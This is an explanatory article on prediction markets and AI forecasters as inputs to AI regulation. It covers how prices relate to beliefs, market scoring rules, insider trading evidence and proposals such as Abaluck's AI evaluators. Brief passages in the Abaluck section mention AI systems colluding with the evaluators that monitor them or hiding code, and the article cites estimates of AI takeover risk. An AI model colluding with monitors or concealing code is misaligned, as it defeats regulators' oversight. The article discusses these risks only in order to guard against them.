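# Using forecasting markets and AI forecasters to oversee AI when the source of a forecast is unknown

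## What is a forecasting market, and what does its price leave out?

A forecasting market, which most economists call a prediction market, is a market in event contracts. These contracts pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. One might pay $1 if a named AI company reports a serious safety incident before the end of June, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 62 cents, anyone who thinks the chance of an incident is above 62 per cent expects to profit by buying, and anyone who thinks it is lower expects to profit by selling. Their orders move the price until neither side wants to trade further, and observers read a price of 62 cents as a probability of 62 per cent.

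Some writers on AI policy want such prices to inform decisions about AI, or even to trigger regulatory action automatically. Others would use AI forecasters, which are AI systems that research a question and return a probability, with or without betting on it. Either way, the decision-maker gets a number without the reasons behind it.

Market prices have often been good forecasts. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, lists early successes, including markets inside Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight. Such markets were small for a long time. US exchanges certified about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to *Prediction Markets* (2026), a notice from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that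 oversees these exchanges. Trading volume passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a June proposal on when the agency may ban a contract as contrary to the public interest. The proposal treats prices as information about the probability of events and lists their usefulness for pooling information among the factors to weigh. The agency approved the final rule on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

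### When a price is not a probability

For years, researchers treated prices as probabilities without much argument. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asked what justified this. He modelled traders who care only about expected profit, are each too small to move the price, and have budgets unrelated to their beliefs. Each trader stakes the whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of $0.75, a "yes" contract costs three times as much as a "no" contract, so demand for the two is equal only if three times as much money backs "yes". Because budgets are unrelated to beliefs, this means 75 per cent of the traders must put the probability above 0.75. In general, the price π solves π = P(q > π), where q is the probability a trader assigns to "yes".

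At a price of 0.75, that condition allows a wide range of average beliefs. If three quarters of the traders believe something just above 0.75 and the rest think the event impossible, the average belief is about 0.56. If three quarters are certain of the event and the rest sit just below 0.75, the average is about 0.94. Manski took the price from a real contract of October 2002 on the removal of Saddam Hussein by the following June, and economists had read it directly as a probability. His model also implies that nobody can infer from the price how much traders disagree, because the price can be the same whether they all believe roughly 0.75 or are split between near-certainty and flat disbelief.

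Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that these results depend heavily on the assumption that traders bet everything they have. They instead assumed logarithmic utility, a standard model in which each extra dollar matters less to richer people. At price π, a trader with wealth y and belief q then buys y(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts, a quantity proportional to the gap between belief and price. Purchases and sales balance when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth if wealth and belief are correlated. Under other attitudes to risk, the price usually stayed within about one percentage point of the average when beliefs were spread evenly over a ten-point range. The gap was larger near 0 and 1, and wherever beliefs differed widely.

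A 2004 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *More on what Prediction Markets Mean*, had already dismissed the question as something of a red herring. It argued that defenders of these markets need only claim that prices predict well, and said Manski had not offered a method that predicts better. That answer is fair for someone who wants only accuracy, but an official deciding whether to act on a price of 0.75 has more reason to care about what Manski found. Broad agreement and a bitter split among experts call for different responses, and the official cannot tell them apart from the price. The weighting by wealth also matters to the official, since one rich trader can outweigh many poor ones.

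Long waits also distort prices, because a bet ties up money until the market settles. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who thinks an event has a 0.60 probability and sees a contract priced at $0.50. She expects to gain ten cents per contract whether the market settles tomorrow or in five years, but over five years the same money in a diversified portfolio might have grown by half. The problem is worse for traders betting against unlikely events. At a price of $0.05, someone who thinks the event even less likely must lock away 95 cents to win five cents, so sceptics stay out and the price stays too high. The general effect is to pull prices towards 0.5.

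Estimates of this bias differ a good deal. An earlier analysis of trades on the exchange Intrade found a bias of roughly 5 to 11 percentage points. Maresca's simulation, which used language models as traders, found 0.72 percentage points for a two-year horizon, and paying interest on open positions removed about 83 per cent of the loss in accuracy. Some of the difference may arise because the simulation gave its traders the same information at both horizons, whereas in real markets distant events are also harder to forecast. Either way, a price of a few cents on a catastrophe ten years off is weak evidence of how likely traders think it is.

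### How a market pays for honest forecasts

A sponsor who wants an honest probability from an expert would be mistaken to pay her in proportion to the probability she gave to the actual outcome, because she can earn more by exaggerating. If she believes an event has a 0.80 chance of happening, reporting 0.80 earns her 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while reporting 1 earns her 0.80.

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if honest reporting maximises the expected reward. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes the most widely used proper scoring rules. One of them, the logarithmic rule, gives a reward of a + b log(r), where r is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and a and b are constants. It penalises misplaced confidence so heavily that exaggerating lowers the expected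 reward.

Hanson turned such a scoring rule into a market. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one if they pay the previous forecaster's score and collect the score for their own forecast. Each trader therefore earns the difference between the two scores, and gains on average only by improving the forecast. The sponsor pays the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's, however many people trade in between.

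In practice a computer program, the market maker, sells contracts at prices that reproduce these payments. Let q₁ be the number of "yes" contracts that traders hold and q₂ the number of "no" contracts. The program keeps track of a cost function,

C = b log( exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) ),

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of the next sliver of a "yes" contract is

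p = exp(q₁/b) / ( exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) ).

This is the logarithmic market scoring rule. With more than two outcomes, both sums simply have more terms.

If b = 100 and a market opens at 0.50 with no contracts sold, a trader must buy 100 × log(0.80/0.20), or about 138.6, "yes" contracts to raise the price to 0.80. These cost 100 × log(0.50/0.20), or $91.63. The average is 66 cents per contract because the price rises as the trader buys. If the event happens, the contracts pay $138.63 and the trader makes $47.00; otherwise, the trader loses the $91.63. The table compares this order with a smaller and a larger one.

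| Price after the trade | "Yes" contracts bought | Cost | Expected result if the true probability is 0.80 | Expected result if it is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 84.7 | $51.08 | +$16.70 | −$8.72 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | $91.63 | +$19.27 | −$22.31 |
| 0.90 | 219.7 | $160.94 | +$14.83 | −$51.08 |

A trader who correctly believes the chance is 0.80 does best by buying until the price reaches 0.80, because contracts cost less than they are worth to her up to that price and more beyond it. A trader who raises the price to 0.80 when the true chance is 0.50 should expect to lose $22.31.

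The sponsor chooses b, which sets the market's liquidity, meaning how much money it takes to move the price by a given amount. At b = 1,000 the same move would cost $916. A higher b also raises the most the sponsor can lose, which is b × log 2 in a yes/no market that opens at 0.50, or $69.31 in the example. Without this subsidy, or some careless traders to profit from, rational people have little reason to trade, since each must suspect that a willing counterparty knows something they don't. Most prediction markets in Chen and Pennock's survey matched buyers with sellers as a stock exchange does, so their traders needed another reason to trade.

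A forecasting market can also be conditional, which means it refunds all bets unless a stated condition is met. Its price estimates how likely an event is given the condition, such as the chance of a serious incident if a government licenses a certain AI model.

Chen and Pennock point out that the guarantee of honesty holds only for a trader who trades once. Even a well-informed trader who plans to trade again may first push the price the wrong way, let others follow, and then profit by correcting it.

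### One order, four traders

In the earlier example of a contract on a safety incident at an AI company, a trader could raise the price from 0.50 to 0.80 by buying 138.6 "yes" contracts. Nobody could tell from the price alone who that trader was.

The buyer could be a careful analyst who has read every public report on the company's systems and concluded that trouble is likely. The buyer could also be an insider, meaning an employee who has seen worrying test results and trades on them in breach of the company's trust, or a thief who has broken into the company's files and read the same results. Or the buyer could be a manipulator, perhaps a competitor, who has no information and thinks $22.31 is a cheap way to make a rival look dangerous to regulators. All four would place the same order and pay $91.63, and the market maker would then quote 0.80.

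The size of an order is no better guide. An employee who knows for certain that an incident has taken place, but has only $91.63 to spend, also stops buying when the price reaches 0.80.

These traders' forecasts differ in provenance, meaning where the information came from and how the trader obtained it. An observer who sees only the price cannot tell whether the information is true or whether the trader obtained it properly, and knowing one does not settle the other. The analyst broke no rule but may have misread the reports, while the insider's test results may be accurate. The thief may have genuine files or a forgery that the company left for intruders to find. A regulator who cares only about accuracy might welcome the insider's trade. A regulator who must defend a decision in court, or who does not want to reward theft, needs to know the forecast's provenance as well as the probability.

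The pattern of trading may give some clue to a forecast's source. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) studied an 18-month market on world events that used the logarithmic rule with b = 150 and paid participants about £70,000 in total. For each trader, it measured the gap between the current price and the price at which that trader had last stopped, then checked whether the trader's next trade tended to close it. In theory, an informed trader, meaning anyone who knows something the price does not yet reflect, should keep pulling the price back towards the same level. Trades by people who did this made prices more accurate, and larger trades improved accuracy more. Large trades by everyone else made prices less accurate. The result held in data from four other sets of markets.

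A few people seem to supply much of the knowledge in a price, and a statistician can sometimes identify them but cannot tell how they got that knowledge. Bossaerts and colleagues write that a trader's edge may come from access to non-public information or from better analysis of public information, and their test cannot distinguish the two. Nor does a trader who looks informed in one market always look informed in others. The trader who most often looked informed did so in 64 markets but not in 42 others. Bossaerts and colleagues count it as an advantage of prediction markets that the operator need not know who holds which information, which is true for a forecasting contest but is the source of the difficulty for a regulator.

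Other records may supply some of the information that the price leaves out. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that US exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities under a rule that takes effect on 29 January 2027. An investigator could begin with a trader's name, but the name does not show what the trader had read, and members of the public looking at the price will not see it.

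### What a perfect market would reveal

Better design or more traders might reduce the market's shortcomings described so far. In economic theory, an ideal market's price reflects all the information its traders hold. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) modeled a small number of traders who each hold part of the relevant information and may bluff or delay trading when that is profitable. He proved that for a broad class of contracts, the price still converges by the end of trading to the value the traders would agree on if they pooled their information.

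Ostrovsky calls these contracts separable. Roughly, a contract is separable if, whenever its value is uncertain, at least one trader has private information that gives them a reason to move the price. The argument is by contradiction. The beliefs of an outsider who learns only from watching the trades must eventually settle. If they settled while the contract's value was still uncertain, separability would guarantee that some trader could keep making money by moving the price, and a trader who maximises profit would not pass up that money.

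Not every event contract is separable. Ostrovsky borrows an example that can be restated with coins. Two people each see the result of a different fair coin toss, and a contract pays $1 if the coins match. Whatever either person sees, the chance of a match is still one half, so neither has a reason to trade away from a price of $0.50. The price can stay there forever, even though their combined information gives the answer. Contracts that pay in exactly one fully specified state of the world are always separable, but a contract on an ordinary question about AI will often pay in many states.

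The result also requires traders to share the same starting beliefs and reason correctly about what others' trades imply. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed, in theory and in an experiment, that separable contracts can fail to pool information when traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that imprecision. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that small changes in what traders privately know can destroy separability. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, cites an analysis of 664 laboratory markets in which prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information.

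Even when everything works, the market delivers only the pooled conclusion. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, argue that a consensus probability is "merely a number" to an analyst who does not know how the experts' information fits together. In their example, a hypothesis has two rivals, and all three are equally likely at the start. One expert has privately ruled out the first rival and another has ruled out the second, so each now gives the hypothesis a probability of one half. Put together, their findings prove the hypothesis, but when they hear each other's probabilities, the outcome depends on what they assume about each other. They arrive at 1 if both assume they ruled out different rivals, stay at one half if both suspect they ruled out the same one, and end near 0.69 with an intermediate assumption.

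An analyst who sees a price of 0.69 cannot reconstruct the proof from it. Even an analyst who sees a price of 1 learns only that the hypothesis is true, not which experiments ruled out the alternatives, whether anyone has checked those experiments, or whether one of the results came from a stolen notebook.

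## Which decisions about AI would rest on these forecasts?

How much a forecast's unknown source matters depends on how the forecast will be used. It is less of a problem for a student choosing a degree than for an agency about to halt a company's research. Published proposals cover both uses and many with stakes in between.

### Subsidised public markets

The most modest proposals would publish more market prices and let people use them as they like. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, 2026) proposes that AI companies, large technology firms and philanthropic donors pay for markets on AI's economic effects. Anyone could trade, using whatever they knew. Some contracts would forecast employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, and would settle on official US statistics, which cover about 830 occupations.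 Others would forecast AI capabilities, such as scores on a named benchmark. A school-leaver might use the prices to choose what to study. A government might use them to decide whether to retrain displaced bookkeepers, since retraining takes years and is wasted if the new occupation is disappearing too.

Such markets need a sponsor because most traders prefer other subjects. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* found that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80 per cent of trading on Polymarket, one of the largest platforms. A sponsor can support a market without betting, by paying traders who post competitive offers to buy and sell, which makes trading cheaper for everyone else. *Proposal liquid prediction markets for AI forecasting*, by an active Polymarket trader who declared a financial interest in the payments, estimates that a small version would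 cost $30 a day on each of ten AI markets for six months, or about $55,000. Sempere's *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* (2026) imagines 100 AI questions with $1 million of liquidity each, though he thinks forecasting groups could put $100 million to better use.

Fradkin and colleagues set four tests for a workable contract. Anyone must be able to check the outcome, the statistic must keep appearing in the same form, the quantity must be too large for a trader to influence, and enough people must care about it. Employment in a major occupation easily passes the first three, but the questions a safety regulator would ask often fail these tests. Fradkin and colleagues reject contracts that depend on one company's voluntary disclosure, and the public may learn of a serious incident at an AI company only if the company discloses it.

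The source of a forecast matters least for the employment contracts, since no insider knows how many bookkeepers the country will employ in five years. It matters more for the benchmark contracts, because the AI companies that would sponsor them also know how their unreleased models score. Fradkin and colleagues propose no rule on whether company staff may trade.

### Markets as a window into AI companies

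Some advocates would welcome trading by those staff. An online post, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, argues that markets could keep the public and policymakers aware of what is happening inside AI companies, because insiders reveal what they know when they trade. It suggests subsidising the most important markets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* similarly says that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who only want information. Nobody would have to act on the prices. The first post says market movements helped bring about Joe Biden's replacement as a presidential candidate in 2024, but offers no evidence that the prices made the difference, rather than the polls and news behind them.

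Traders already bet on AI companies' private decisions. In October 2026, Polymarket showed a 40 per cent chance that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors the figure was far too high to ignore. Traders might have been acting on a plan leaked by someone at Anthropic, or they might only have read the essay in which its chief executive had called for a slower pace a few weeks earlier.

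The post on transparency concedes that dangerous information might leak, that people might behave worse if they expected markets to expose them, and that company staff might grow richer from their advantage. Employers also object. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* describes companies scrambling to stop employees betting on confidential information, at a time when bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. In March 2026, Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* reported that few of the more than 100 companies and advisers contacted had explicit rules. According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, OpenAI bars trades in which inside knowledge creates an unfair advantage, but those are the trades that would let the market reveal what is happening inside the company.

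### Forecasts written for officials

Other forecasters work for a particular reader. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a two-day workshop to support US policymakers. About 20 experienced forecasters and AI specialists worked from four scenarios for 2030, identified developments that would make each more likely, and forecast how policies might affect those developments. Five or six people answered a typical question, and the organisers published the median. In a comparison concerning hardware policy, the forecasters put the chance of more than ten developers being at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51 per cent in one case and 68 per cent in the other. With so few forecasters, one or two people changing their minds could produce much of that gap, and Metaculus warned that its figures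 had "low to moderate resilience".

A more recent competition tied forecasts more directly to decisions. Forecasters gave probabilities for five AI scenarios, and entrants used them to write 29 pieces of advice on a four-page template like those that political leaders receive.

The organisers of such exercises know who made each forecast, so an official who doubts a figure can ask those people for their reasons, which is impossible with a market price. But being able to question a figure does not make it useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that decision-makers have historically made little use of forecasts, partly because knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening does little to help them judge whether a policy would change that chance. It recommends asking how the forecast differs under different policies and preparing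 for a range of futures, though a forecast conditional on a policy does not always show what the policy would cause.

### When the number sets off an action

Sempere proposes letting some forecasts trigger the release of money. A donor might promise $100 million for use after an AI-enabled cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage. If the promise took effect when a trusted forecast of such an attack reached a set level, such as 5, 50 or 75 per cent, the money could arrive before the attack. Donors who think the threat is imaginary could still sign up, because they would expect never to pay. A false alarm would waste money but would not stop anyone's work. The scheme depends heavily on the forecast being trustworthy, however, and Sempere warns that organisers can turn forecasts into propaganda by asking leading questions or picking sympathetic forecasters.

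Governments could also use market prices to choose policies. The Tony Blair Institute's *A Prediction (Worth Testing)* (2022), which is about government in general, gives the example of a school board choosing among three literacy programmes. The board opens a market on each, adopts the programme with the highest price and cancels all bets on the other two. This is a small version of futarchy, Hanson's proposal to vote on goals and adopt the policies that markets predict will best achieve them. Anyone could trade, including the teachers who would run the programmes.

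*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal limit on forecast risk. People from several outside organisations would get the same access to an AI company as its employees. Each organisation would estimate how much existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control) the company's work would create over a coming period. The government would require the weighted average of these estimates to stay below a limit such as 1 per cent a month. A company near the limit could either slow down or carry on with safer methods.

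Lifland and colleagues derive that limit from a worked example. They suppose that an unrestrained race would carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months would together create a risk of about 42 per cent. Lifland and colleagues call the limit enormously high and compare it with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

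Here everyone knows that the forecasters have inside information, so the government need not wonder whether somebody stole it. The weak point is the assessors' judgement. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to press assessors for low estimates. They also worry that a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. For these reasons they would start with simpler rules, such as limits on how much computing power companies may use to improve their models. Assessors also have little practice at putting a number on risk. Lifland and colleagues note that an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains no quantitative estimates of risk.

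### Abaluck's trigger

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, would give a similar task to AI forecasters. A government agency or its contractor would build several of these "evaluators" on top of the most advanced models. Each could read, but not alter, the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Working independently, the evaluators would estimate the probability of named disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carried on as planned. These disasters include a biological catastrophe after a model's release and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Regulators would follow the probabilities on a dashboard.

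If the headline probability passed a set level, the company would have to pause developing new frontier models while human auditors examined its work. Meanwhile, the evaluators would estimate the chance of disaster if work resumed, and the company could restart once that figure had fallen for a fixed period. Existing safety commitments often take effect only after a model has demonstrated a dangerous ability. Abaluck objects that developers may be testing for the wrong ability, or may discover a dangerous one too late.

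He does not settle on a trigger level. His one example is that a risk of extinction above 10 per cent within a year would require immediate action. If the dashboard covered several disasters, a rule fixed in advance would combine their probabilities, perhaps by taking the highest.

To stop arguments over what a forecast meant, each question would be as precise as a market contract. Abaluck's template has five parts:

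| Part of the question | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives the public general access to GPT-7 through its programming interface before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place and population | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

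The last part would be hard to settle. Fradkin and colleagues reject contracts on what AI "caused", because nobody can observe how events would have gone without it. The first part creates another difficulty, because if a high forecast leads regulators to stop the release of GPT-7, the condition is never met and nobody learns whether the forecast was right.

Evidence that the evaluators deserve trust must therefore come from more frequent events. Before regulators relied on the evaluators, Abaluck would test them on questions such as when companies will release new models, how unreleased models will score on benchmarks, and how well models can persuade people to take costly actions. He would compare their forecasts with market prices and with the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy. The superforecasters would continue to supplement the evaluators until the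 evaluators matched their accuracy. These are sensible tests, but an evaluator might predict release dates well just by reading project plans, and its skill at judging a catastrophe that has never happened is much harder to check.

Abaluck also wants to protect the companies' secrets. An evaluator based on Claude could expose OpenAI's code to Anthropic, so the evaluators would run on isolated machines and send out only their probabilities and sealed explanations for regulators. The companies would not know which models were evaluating them, partly to make it harder for their own AI systems to collude with the evaluators. Auditors would check that the records were complete, and companies that hid records could lose permission to train models or face criminal charges. Abaluck accepts that nobody can entirely prevent an AI system from hiding code, and wants the evaluators to allow for this in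 their forecasts.

Of all these proposals, regulators would know the most about where a forecast came from under Abaluck's. They would know which records each evaluator had read and that it had read them lawfully. They would know less about how it got from those records to a probability, because they would have only its own explanation, and the public would see at most the probability.

Abaluck's proposal also reintroduces some uncertainty about the source of forecasts. He wants the evaluators to take account of prices on public prediction markets, and suggests that companies give employees money to trade on internal ones. A public price might already reflect leaked test results that an evaluator has also read in the company's files. An evaluator that didn't allow for this would count the results twice.

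### What governments and companies have adopted

As of early December 2026, no government or company appears to have adopted a forecast-based trigger for AI. Anthropic has instead adopted a fixed waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced this at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with other voluntary steps and principles for legislation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise wholly inadequate. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A waiting period is easy to check and needs no forecast, but it lasts just as long for a harmless model as for a dangerous one.

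Amodei's principles include the kind of access that a forecast-based rule would need. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they include evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's.

Automatic rules could also use measurements of current systems. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from banking regulation, which makes banks hold more capital against riskier assets. One of its measures multiplies a model's training compute by scores for its autonomy and reach, and a higher result would bring stricter controls, such as more audits or less access to tools. Regulators would still have to estimate those scores, but they could inspect what the model can do today instead of judging a forecast of disaster.

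Even Mehta's scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, assigned to two US agencies, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, neither of which can make companies report AI incidents. Abaluck's evaluators would need a law giving them access to the companies' code and research notes, and regulators would need the authority to stop a company's work because of a forecast.

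## How much of a price comes from leaked information, and does it matter?

Abaluck's evaluators could not read an AI company's files until a law gave them access. The company's own staff work with those files, and some exchanges let people bet anonymously, so public prices may already contain inside information. The amount affects how a regulator should interpret the prices, and specialists disagree about whether the leaks do more harm than good.

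Most of the evidence comes from Polymarket, because it records its trades on a public blockchain. The record shows which wallet made each trade, but not the owner's name or what the owner knew.

### Who makes prices accurate?

In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Roberto Gomez-Cram reports that about 3 per cent of Polymarket accounts earn persistent profits and bring most of the new information into prices. The majority supply most of the trading volume without improving accuracy, and their losses fund the profits of the informed minority. These results come from a study in which Gomez-Cram and three other economists, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, tested the usual explanation for good market forecasts, the wisdom of crowds, in which many people each know a little and their errors cancel out. The study covered 1.72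 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trades from 2023 to 2025.

Among 1.72 million accounts, some will win repeatedly by chance. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the method the economists used to separate skill from luck. They kept the events, sizes, prices and times of each account's real bets, but chose at random whether it had bought or sold. They flipped all bets on the same event together, so that "Trump wins" and "Harris loses" stayed linked. Repeating this 10,000 times gave the range of profits the account could have made by choosing sides at random. An account counted as skilled if fewer than 5 per cent of the simulated histories were at least as profitable as the real one.

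By this test 3.14 per cent of accounts were skilled. Another 29 per cent made money but not enough to rule out luck, and nearly all the rest lost money. The 3 per cent figure is weak evidence of skill by itself, since up to 5 per cent of people tossing coins would also pass. Repeated success is better evidence. Of the accounts that passed on one set of events, 44 per cent passed again on a separate set, compared with about 5 per cent at most from luck alone. Studies of mutual-fund managers have found a repeat rate of roughly 10 per cent.

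Evidence from Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, supports the same conclusion. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the make-up of Kalshi's traders was heavily skewed during the last month of an election, but this did not bias the price. The paper attributes this to prices following informed traders, who stand ready to buy or sell whenever prices drift. It could not establish whether Kalshi's traders had worked out the price independently or matched the prices on other exchanges. Such matching would also carry a leak from one exchange to another, so the same price on two exchanges is not necessarily independent confirmation.

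Skill does not prove inside access. As Nechepurenko points out, a sports bettor who reads injury news quickly, a weather modeller, a journalist with good contacts and an official with classified documents could all pass the test. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency account for about nine tenths of Polymarket's volume, and skill means something different in each. One day before companies announced their earnings, Polymarket correctly forecast 78 per cent of the outcomes the economists examined, against 62 per cent for Wall Street analysts. It is hard to tell whether better analysis or leaks explain the difference, because some of a company's staff already know the result by then.

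The test also misses anyone who bets on a single event. Such an account has only two possible simulated histories, the real one and its mirror image, so its profit can't be distinguished from chance. The economists therefore restricted their main analysis to accounts that had traded in at least ten events, and used a separate rule to look for single-event insiders. This rule flagged 1,950 accounts that opened within seven days before an event, traded only in that event, made at least $1,000 and placed no trades after it ended. Their average profit was about $15,000 and the median was about $2,800.

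The news site crypto.news reports that these 1,950 accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, but were too concentrated in separate events to explain the market's overall accuracy. Their trading also did not significantly reduce pricing errors. Their bets did predict how events turned out, but this is partly because the rule selects only accounts that made a profit. The rule could also select newcomers who joined for a famous event, single-use trading bots, and people who open a new account for each bet to protect their privacy.

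Leaks therefore seem to explain little of Polymarket's average accuracy. But that average is a poor guide to contracts on AI companies, because so many of the markets behind it are about sports and cryptocurrency. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) used 41.6 million trades on Kalshi to compare contracts about a particular person or company with contracts on broad quantities such as inflation or share indices. Informed trades moved prices more in the first group than in any other category on the exchange. A contract on whether Anthropic will pause training belongs in the first group.

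One example is a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, fraternity members bet on what they had heard, and the price fell from roughly 70 cents to 30. Most of the movement in that market seems to have come from this one leak.

### Can a search for insiders count too many?

Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir, two law professors, went looking for insiders across the whole of Polymarket. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, describe a screen of more than 93,000 markets and nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each combination of a wallet and a market, since an insider may know about one event and nothing else. A pair scored highly if

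- the bet was large compared with other people's bets,
- it was large compared with the same wallet's usual bets,
- it made a profit,
- it came shortly before the event, and
- the wallet's money was concentrated on one side.

The screen flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9 per cent of the time and made about $143 million in anomalous profit. Mitts and Ofir say this is almost certainly a lower bound, because they left out positions below $500, looked only at purchases, and could not detect insiders who deliberately kept their bets small.

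The screen can also count too many people as informed. If 1,000 people with no information each buy a contract at 50 cents, about 500 will win. A screen that gives credit for profit will pick more of those 500 than of the losers, so the people it picks will have a high win rate. Mitts and Ofir compared their result with random shuffles and found it more than 60 standard deviations above chance. But shuffling removes the bias only if each shuffle repeats the selection. The size of the sample also accounts for part of that number. With 210,718 independent bets at even odds, one standard deviation is about 0.11 percentage points, so an edge of about 6.5 points would reach 60 standard deviations. A large group of moderately skilled bettors could produce that edge without inside information.

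The averages also look odd for a population of insiders. The $143 million averages about $680 per flagged pair. Each wallet in the data has more than four flagged pairs on average, which fits regular traders better than employees who each know one secret. Gomez-Cram and his colleagues applied their one-event rule to the same platform over an overlapping period and found 1,950 accounts with total profits of about $29 million. The two totals measure different things, but the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on the definition used. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that a profitable trade may have been a hedge against a loss elsewhere, and that they can't rule out coincidence.

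Narrower searches have the same difficulty. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 bets on unlikely outcomes by 12,355 Polymarket wallets and identified 152 suspicious wallets in military markets. The group calls such wallets Orcas. According to its *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, an Orca bets on only one or two types of market and wins at least 75 per cent of its longshots. The 152 wallets won more than $8 million in total. More than half of all Orcas placed their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account.

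This definition also requires winning. About one in ten uninformed buyers of a single contract at 10 cents would win and have a perfect record, so the pattern is persuasive only for wallets that won several such bets. Comparing types of market is a better way to avoid mistaking luck for inside information, because luck should not favour one type over another. The group made this comparison in *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* and found the most signs of inside trading where small groups of insiders decide the outcome, above all in military and defence markets.

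### OpenAI, Google and the Iran strike

Individual cases are stronger evidence than any of these totals. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential company information to bet on prediction markets. Separately, 13 wallets with no trading history had staked about $309,000 shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser. Mitts and Ofir also list the browser launch among the events that a trader seemed to know about in advance. The wallets could belong to 13 people or to one, and there is no public evidence that the dismissed employee owned any of them. An outsider who spotted a hint of the launch could have made the same bets, though 13 newcomers doing so at once would be a remarkable coincidence.

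If these bets did come from a leak, the public gained very little from it, because traders who watched the market only learned slightly early that a browser was coming. In a similar case, US prosecutors say that a Google engineer made about $1.2 million on contracts about the company's unreleased list of the year's most popular searches. The cases in *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) also include bets on the release date of Google's Gemini 3.0 model. None of these cases concerned a safety problem at an AI company, so it remains untested whether insider trading can give early warning of danger inside a laboratory, as its advocates hope.

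The most alarming cases involve military secrets. In the hours before the US and Israeli strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, six new wallets bought contracts on a strike by that date for as little as 10 cents and made about $1.2 million. One placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price was 17 cents, and made about $553,000.

### Can the price itself reveal a leak?

Another way to find leaks is to look at how the price moved before the news. Nechepurenko built the ForesightFlow score to measure this:

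score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

A score of 0 means the price moved only after the news was out, and a score of 1 means it had already moved all the way by then. In the Bezos market, if we take 70 cents as the opening price, the score is (0.30 − 0.70)/(0 − 0.70), or about 0.57, so more than half of the movement came before the public knew the answer.

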